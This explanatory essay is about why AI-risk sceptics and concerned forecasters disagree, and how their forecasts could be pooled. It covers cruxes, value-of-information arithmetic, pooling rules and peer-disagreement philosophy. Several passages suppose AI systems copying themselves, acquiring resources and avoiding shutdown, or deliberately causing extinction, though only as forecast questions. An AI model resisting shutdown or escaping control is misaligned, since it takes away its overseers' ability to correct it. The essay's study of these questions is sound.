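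At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both positions, and each side's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched the other's own. Both groups knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone would be hard. Both also knew that the concerned group thought competition would make AI companies careless and that *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was unsolved.

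A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' summary left out an important argument, the first on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right. This mirrors the sceptics' own leading argument, that catastrophe would require many things to go wrong. Whether people start from a low or a high probability of catastrophe will depend on whether they think of catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires a long chain of events.

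Rosenberg and colleagues consider the results moderate evidence that poor engagement is not the main explanation. They acknowledge that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach. The test is also weaker for the concerned participants, who put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics.

### What a crux is worth

If the groups disagreed mainly about what would happen by 2030, learning the answers to the right questions should bring their forecasts closer together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

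An event that would greatly change someone's mind is a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured each crux's *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. It can be calculated from log loss. Someone who gives an event probability p expects a log loss of

H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p)

This is zero if she is certain and highest at 50%. The value of a crux is the amount by which she expects its answer to reduce this loss:

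value = H(forecast now) − [P(yes) × H(forecast if yes) + P(no) × H(forecast if no)]

Suppose Ines gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Her crux is whether, by 2030, evaluators will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they will. She would raise her forecast to 34% if they do and lower it to 14% if they don't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%.

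Her expected loss is 0.500 now. It would be 0.641 after a yes and 0.405 after a no, or 0.476 in expectation. Resolving the crux would therefore reduce her expected loss by 0.025, about 5% of the 0.500 reduction she would get from an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen. A question can score only 5% on this measure even if its answer would move her forecast from 20% to either 34% or 14%.

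The best questions in the project were about as informative as this. Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own most informative question and found that its median value was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. But different questions mattered to different people. The table shows median answers for five of the cruxes, so the numbers in a row come from different people and don't fit together as Ines's do.

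| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
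| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. The median sceptic would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers, although the concerned group would give some weight to one among superforecasters.

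Some popular topics had no informational value for the median member of either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, or thought 4% growth would not be very surprising.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing their forecasts closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, the *value of discrimination*, to estimate how much a crux should reduce the pair's disagreement.

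Suppose Tomas gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. He thinks there is a 10% chance that the evaluators will find the dangerous abilities. If they do, he would raise his forecast to 5.5%, and if they don't, he would lower it to 0.5%. He and Ines are now 19 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to 28.5 points if the evaluators find the abilities and shrink to 13.5 if they don't.

To average these two gaps, we need a single probability for a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric pool of the two forecasts, which for 30% and 10% is 17.9%. The expected gap is then 0.179 × 28.5 + 0.821 × 13.5, or 16.2 points, so resolving the crux should close about 15% of the original gap.

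Learning the answer can narrow the expected gap only because Ines and Tomas disagree about how likely a yes is. A consistent forecaster's current forecast is the average of what she would say after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If both gave a yes the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 19 points, however strongly they reacted to the answer. It could even grow if one answer would reverse which of them was more worried. For a question to be a good crux, therefore, the two people must predict its answer differently, and the answer must change their views of the main question.

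In the project, the best crux for bringing people together was the one about dangerous abilities, which asked whether the evaluation organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find them. It was the strongest such crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the pair with the median result, the numbers were:

| | Risk now | Chance of a yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
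|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael, concerned | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake, sceptic | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

Yael and Blake are 22.7 points apart now. The gap would be 30.3 points after a yes and 19.2 after a no. With a pooled probability of 22% for a yes, the expected gap is 21.7 points, about 1 point smaller than now. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement. Nearly all of this reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if the evaluators find nothing, and Blake's forecast hardly changes either way.

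The same arithmetic explains why some answers should widen a disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, which would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at 0.0000001% and would not change her forecast in response to the researchers' views. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would become less worried, and Claire thought there was a 1% chance. They will therefore most likely not become less worried, which would raise Riley's forecast, so the gap should grow from 30 points to about 33.

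#### Could one question close most of the gap?

The draft agreement could close the whole gap between Ines and Tomas because they disagreed only about its contents. A question due in 2030 could do the same for AI risk only if almost all of the danger became visible by then. Suppose Ines puts the risk at 20% and would drop to 2% if the answer were no. Even if a yes would raise her estimate to 90%, she must think there is about a 20% chance of a yes. She would have to expect nearly every path to catastrophe to produce the same warning sign within a few years, though the catastrophe itself could come decades later.

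The sceptics' low forecasts also limit how much they can expect any question to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% would contradict herself if she gave more than a 10% chance of learning something that would take her to 1% or above, because those cases alone would put her current forecast above 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already. This is a reason to doubt that such questions exist, but it isn't proof, because people can disagree about the answer to a decisive question, as Ines and Tomas did about the draft agreement. Their whole dispute would then depend on a question that someone could soon check, and the AI participants found no such question.

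These results don't completely rule out different short-term expectations as an explanation. Ten cruxes that each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement would together remove 40%. Real cruxes overlap, so the total would probably be lower, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once.

The 5% also depends on how one measures disagreement. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The increase is less than one percentage point, but the odds would rise tenfold. That would be a major change of mind for a group that gave little weight to theoretical arguments.

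#### What would count as a yes?

The evaluators' question resolves yes only if they conclude by the end of 2030 that a leading AI system can plan how to replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. One sceptic objected that a system might be only barely capable of all three, and that people would probably respond to the discovery by strengthening their safeguards. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post thought that one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

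The two sides could therefore see the same test results and still argue about whether the crux had come true. They could also agree that it had and disagree about what that meant. Some concerned participants said this would worry them more because dangerous AI would be closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. A crux agreed in advance is most useful if people also write down how they would treat a partial or ambiguous result.

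### Nearly the same risk over a thousand years

The two groups came much closer to agreeing when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The harms were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
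| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these harms in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of severe harm according to the concerned group and 30% according to the sceptics. These are medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%.

Both groups also gave AI a high chance of surpassing people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to take a long time to automate, robots to lag behind software, and people to hold back some powerful systems because of cost or collective decisions.

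This is the strongest evidence for any of the four explanations, because it traces much of the dispute to how soon dangerous AI would arrive. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. Under the wider definition, people could also reach similar totals while imagining quite different disasters, and forecasters have no track record of predicting events as far off as the year 3023.

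Participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said they would become more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said they would not change their forecasts. As with the troop movement, people interpreted the same event in opposite ways. Some saw such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, others as proof that people had learned to control powerful AI.

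### Different starting points

The last explanation is that the dispute about AI reflects a broader difference in worldview. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. In effect, each side based its prior on a different set of past cases.

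Rosenberg and colleagues also observed that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that we can't call this a general habit without knowing whether the group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against such a break.

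A third reader accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had not persuaded people with good forecasting records. That is some evidence against the argument, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the sceptics' records come from questions that resolve within a few years, and the organisers had selected the sceptics for their low forecasts. The project covered only AI, so it doesn't show whether the two groups would also disagree about theoretical arguments on topics such as pandemics or economics.

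### An audience that did move

People do sometimes change their estimates of AI risk after a discussion. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, who had co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

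Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies faced few obstacles. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

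| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People moved more when they had heard less beforehand. Vinokur and Burnstein found the same pattern among students, who moved more when they discussed obscure facts than when they discussed familiar controversies. This suggests that the sceptics and concerned participants barely moved partly because they had already taken most of the arguments into account. People's starting estimates did not predict who would move, so the Harvard results don't show that people with moderate views are easier to persuade. The expert row is based on only two people who changed their answers.

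Kestin and Soares list several reasons for caution. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than most AI researchers in an earlier survey. About half of the 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. One of the researchers was the speaker, and no comparison group heard a sceptic instead. The audience became more confident as well as more worried, and confidence rose most among people who had known only a little about the subject. Attendees answered the second survey straight after the event, so the results can't show whether either change lasted.

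## What a combined number means when discussion has not produced agreement

After eight weeks of discussion, the median sceptic in the project run by Rosenberg and colleagues put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. A minister who wants one number can still combine the two medians, which gives 10.1% with the linear pool and 1.7% with the geometric pool. The two rules agreed to within a tenth of a point for the ceasefire, but here her choice of rule changes the answer sixfold, far more than the discussion changed either camp's forecast.

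### The formula and the guest list

The answer also depends on how many people from each camp the organiser invites. Suppose, for simplicity, that every sceptic says 0.12% and every concerned participant says 20%.

| Share of the panel that is concerned | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5.1% | 0.45% | 0.12% |
| Half | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Three quarters | 15.0% | 6.2% | 20% |

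The real forecasts varied within each camp. The median of all 22 was 2.2%, which nobody had forecast. It fell halfway between the sceptics' highest forecast, 2%, and the concerned participants' lowest, 2.4%. The mean was 12.1%.

None of these figures estimates what informed people in general believe. Rosenberg and colleagues had good reason to leave out people with views in between, because they wanted to study a disagreement, but an average of the 22 participants' forecasts partly reflects that choice.

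The wording of the question matters too. Participants also forecast whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 1% and 32%. Their linear pool is 16.5% and their geometric pool is 6.4%, so the choice of formula changes the answer to this question by a factor of 2.6.

### What the average could stand for

If the camps still have private evidence, the average usually poorly approximates what someone with everyone's evidence would say, because averaging dilutes the private evidence.

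Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes an exception. Under restrictive conditions, the geometric pool matches the answer of an ideal Bayesian who treats everyone's opinions as evidence. The forecasters must share a prior and state a probability for every detailed possibility, not just for the event. In the card game, Ines gave cards 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/3 each, while Tomas gave cards 1 to 4 1/4 each. The geometric mean of their probabilities is the same for cards 1, 2 and 3 and zero for card 4, so rescaling the means to add up to 1 gives each of the first three cards 1/3. The probability of a 3 or a 4 is therefore 1/3, which is correct on their joint evidence. Pooling only their probabilities for the event, 1/3 and 1/2, would give 41%.

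The AI camps don't meet these conditions. They forecast a single event and some cruxes, and they seem to have started from different priors.

After eight weeks, the camps probably had little private evidence left that they could put into words. If so, the remaining gap comes mainly from different priors or different interpretations of the same evidence, and there is no fuller body of evidence for the average to approximate. The average can still serve as a compromise, though it may be a number that no one believes. A committee that must publish one figure may want to give every member an equal say, and Dietrich and List think linear pooling is defensible on this kind of ground.

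The average can also describe uncertainty about whom to trust. If the minister thinks each camp is equally likely to have the right number, her own probability should be the linear pool, 10.1%. Even if she gives the concerned camp only a 1% chance of being right, her probability is 0.32%, nearly three times the sceptics' figure.

Someone who hedges between forecasters has to change the weights as evidence comes in. A minister who gives equal weight to Yael, who was concerned, and Blake, a sceptic, starts with a combined forecast of about 11.6%. Yael gave a 31.5% chance that evaluators would find dangerous abilities by 2030, and Blake gave 15%. If the evaluators do find them, the minister should raise Yael's weight from 50% to 68%.

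| | Yael | Blake | Minister, with updated trust | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 20.7% | 15.4% |
| They don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 8.8% | 9.8% |

If she keeps averaging Yael and Blake equally, she reacts too little to either answer.

### Should the forecasters themselves move?

Philosophers have debated whether people who disagree should each adopt something like the average of their views. The debate usually concerns *epistemic peers*, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) reviews the main positions.

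#### Conciliationism

David Christensen imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each owes $43. Another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should lose confidence and give the two answers equal credence. His argument has three premises:

1. The other person is a peer.
2. In explaining the disagreement, neither may rely on the reasoning that is in dispute. The first friend can't say that the second must have slipped because the answer is $43.
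3. Without that reasoning, neither has grounds to think that the other is more likely to have made the mistake.

Adam Elga's *equal weight view* similarly holds that if someone thought beforehand that she and a friend were equally likely to judge a claim correctly, she should still think so after learning that they disagree. Elga finds it absurd to treat the disagreement itself as evidence that she is the better judge.

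Neither friend should conclude that the share is $44, because nobody's calculation supports that figure. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks that 0.12% and 20% are equally likely to be the right probability arrives at 10.1% as a hedge. If she thinks the right number probably lies between them, she can respect both camps equally and still not know whether to average probabilities or log odds.

The AI camps could reject the first premise. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, while the concerned participants generally knew more about AI, although several also had strong public forecasting records. The two camps also had different worldviews, so if they must set aside all their disputed reasoning, they have little left to judge the other side's reliability by.

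Jennifer Lackey rejects the second premise. In her example, a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Because she has no reason to doubt the sum, she can rely on it to conclude that something is wrong with the colleague, even though he disputes it. This is convincing for simple arithmetic, where her evidence is overwhelming. A sceptic would need to be nearly as certain about a forecast for 2100 to dismiss the concerned camp in the same way.

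#### The total evidence view

In 2005, Thomas Kelly argued that the opinions of two peers cancel out, leaving both with the evidence they had before, so whoever judged that evidence correctly should hold firm. He later qualified this with his *total evidence view*, which holds that a person should consider both the original evidence and the evidence that the disagreement provides about her own reasoning. How far she should change her opinion depends on the strength of each.

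Kelly's view avoids an odd consequence of always splitting the difference. If one camp says 1% and the other says 20%, the midpoint is 10.5% whether the arguments and facts about AI support 1% or 20%. It seems wrong that what people ought to believe after discussing the evidence should not depend on what the evidence supports.

But both camps think they have read the evidence correctly, so each could accept Kelly's view, decide that the other had made the mistake, and keep its opinion. Kelly can reply that he is describing what makes an opinion rational, and that people can apply a correct standard badly. That reply doesn't help a minister who can't judge the evidence about AI herself. If Kelly is right, the average would match the right answer only by luck, but his view gives her no other number to use.

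#### Permissivism

Richard Feldman's *uniqueness thesis* holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards a claim. If this is true and the camps have the same evidence, at least one of them has made a mistake. Feldman concluded that peers who disagree should suspend judgment. He was discussing outright belief, and a forecaster who has to give a probability has no obvious way to follow his advice.

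*Permissivists* think that the same evidence can allow more than one rational credence. One reason is that the evidence may not determine which prior to start from. If both 0.12% and 20% are permissible, learning that Yael's forecast is 22.9% does not show a sceptic that either of them made a mistake. Both can keep their forecasts, and the average is just another number that someone might rationally hold.

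Someone can accept some permissiveness and still doubt that it covers a gap this large, since the concerned camp's odds are 208 times the sceptics'. Another worry is arbitrariness, because a forecaster who thinks she could just as rationally have ended up with the other camp's number needs a reason to act on her own, much as Hanson's siblings needed a reason to trust their own priors. Two forecasts can also both be rational although one is much more accurate. The minister wants accuracy, so learning that both camps are reasonable doesn't solve her problem.

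### Agreement by repeated averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a group could reach agreement by averaging repeatedly. Each person assigns weights to everyone's forecasts, including their own, replaces their forecast with the weighted average, and then repeats the averaging with the new forecasts. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later defended this as a model of rational consensus, in which the weights represent how much people respect one another's judgment.

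Suppose each AI camp gives its own forecast a weight of 0.9 and the other camp's a weight of 0.1. Each round then multiplies the gap between the two forecasts by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, shrinking it by a fifth.

| Rounds | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 2.1% | 18.0% | 15.9 |
| 5 | 6.8% | 13.3% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 9.0% | 11.1% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 0.2 |

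Both camps approach 10.1% without anyone learning anything about AI. In Aumann's setting, Ines revises her forecast because she can infer something from Tomas's number about what he has seen. Here the sceptics learn nothing new from the second round, because the concerned camp's revised forecast is only a mixture of two numbers they already knew.

Lehrer and Wagner argued that someone who refuses to change her forecast is in effect giving the other person's judgment no weight, which is hard to justify if she respects it even a little. But a weight of 0.1 is a lot to ask of the sceptics, because it would raise their forecast almost eighteenfold in the first round. If everyone averages log odds instead of probabilities, with the same weights, they end at 1.7% rather than 10.1%, so even people who agree on the weights still have to choose which scale to average on.

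The method also gives stubborn people more influence. If the sceptics give the concerned camp a weight of 0.02, while the concerned camp still gives them 0.1, both camps end at 3.4%. If the sceptics give the concerned camp no weight, both end at 0.12%.

The main objection is that the method assumes the camps respect each other's judgment, which is what they dispute. Each side's weights depend on whether it thinks a good record on short-term questions matters more than knowledge of AI, and averaging cannot settle that disagreement. In a survey after the project, seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics. But people can find their opponents pleasant and well prepared without thinking they should change their own forecasts in response to their opponents'.

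### What to tell a decision-maker

*One pooled figure* is useful when the minister has to compare AI with other risks or put a probability into a cost-benefit calculation. It hides the disagreement and the choice of formula. A panel whose members all say 10% gives almost the same linear pool as a panel split evenly between 0.12% and 20%.

She can use *both camps' figures* to check whether the dispute affects her decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the risk is at least 0.05%. Both camps' medians, 0.12% and 20%, are above that, so she can buy it without deciding who is right. If the threshold is 30%, both are below it, so she can decline it. She needs to choose between the camps or combine their forecasts only if the threshold is between the two medians. Blake argued similarly that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because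 both are far too high. This approach works for a single yes-or-no decision, but less well if she has to divide a budget between AI and pandemics.

Two medians also hide differences within each camp. Members of the same camp disagreed about the cruxes, which led Rosenberg and colleagues to suspect that they were measuring many views instead of two. A minister who sees two numbers may also pick the one that suits her.

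She can judge the figures better if they come with reasons. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Sorting reasons this way would help her because she can remove a difference in definitions by rewording the question. A moral disagreement should affect what she does about a risk but not how probable she thinks it is.

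Forecasts can also be combined into a range. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss imprecise pooling, in which forecasts of 20% and 40% might become an interval from 20% to 40%. For the AI camps, the interval would run from 0.12% to 20%, or from 0.0001% to 55% if it covered every participant. A range avoids false precision, but it doesn't show where most forecasts lie, and it can only stay the same or widen as people are added.

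Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, would also ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence for a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the other 3/6 is ignorance. A single probability of 1/3, based on the three visible sides, does not show how much is unknown.

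Lohn shows that the two AI camps could even agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. He uses their starting medians of 0.1% and 25%, and divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

In this case, the camps would disagree only about how much evidence there is that things will go well. These answers are hypothetical, because nobody asked the participants. Lohn expects, judging from their stated reasons, that the concerned camp saw more evidence for a catastrophe and the sceptics saw more evidence against. The minister would still need a way to combine the answers. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The combined figure is 32% if the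 rest of each assessment is ignorance. It is 4.2% if the rest is evidence against and he applies *Dempster's rule*, a standard way to combine such assessments. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of results is an important shortcoming.

*Forecasts conditional on cruxes* show the minister what to watch for. She could decide now what she will do if evaluators find dangerous abilities by 2030, before anyone has an interest in disputing the result. These forecasts are less useful if she must act today, and most of the gap between the camps would remain whatever the evaluators find.

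She could also mistake these forecasts for estimates of what a policy would achieve. On a question about AI regulation, the concerned camp's median risk was 18% if the regulation passed by 2030 and 28% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants were considering everything the event would tell them about the world in 2030, so the ten-point gap may reflect more than the regulation's effect. A government might pass strict rules because it cares about safety, or because AI has already done something alarming. To learn whether the forecasters think her own regulation would reduce the risk, she would have to ask them to hold everything else constant.
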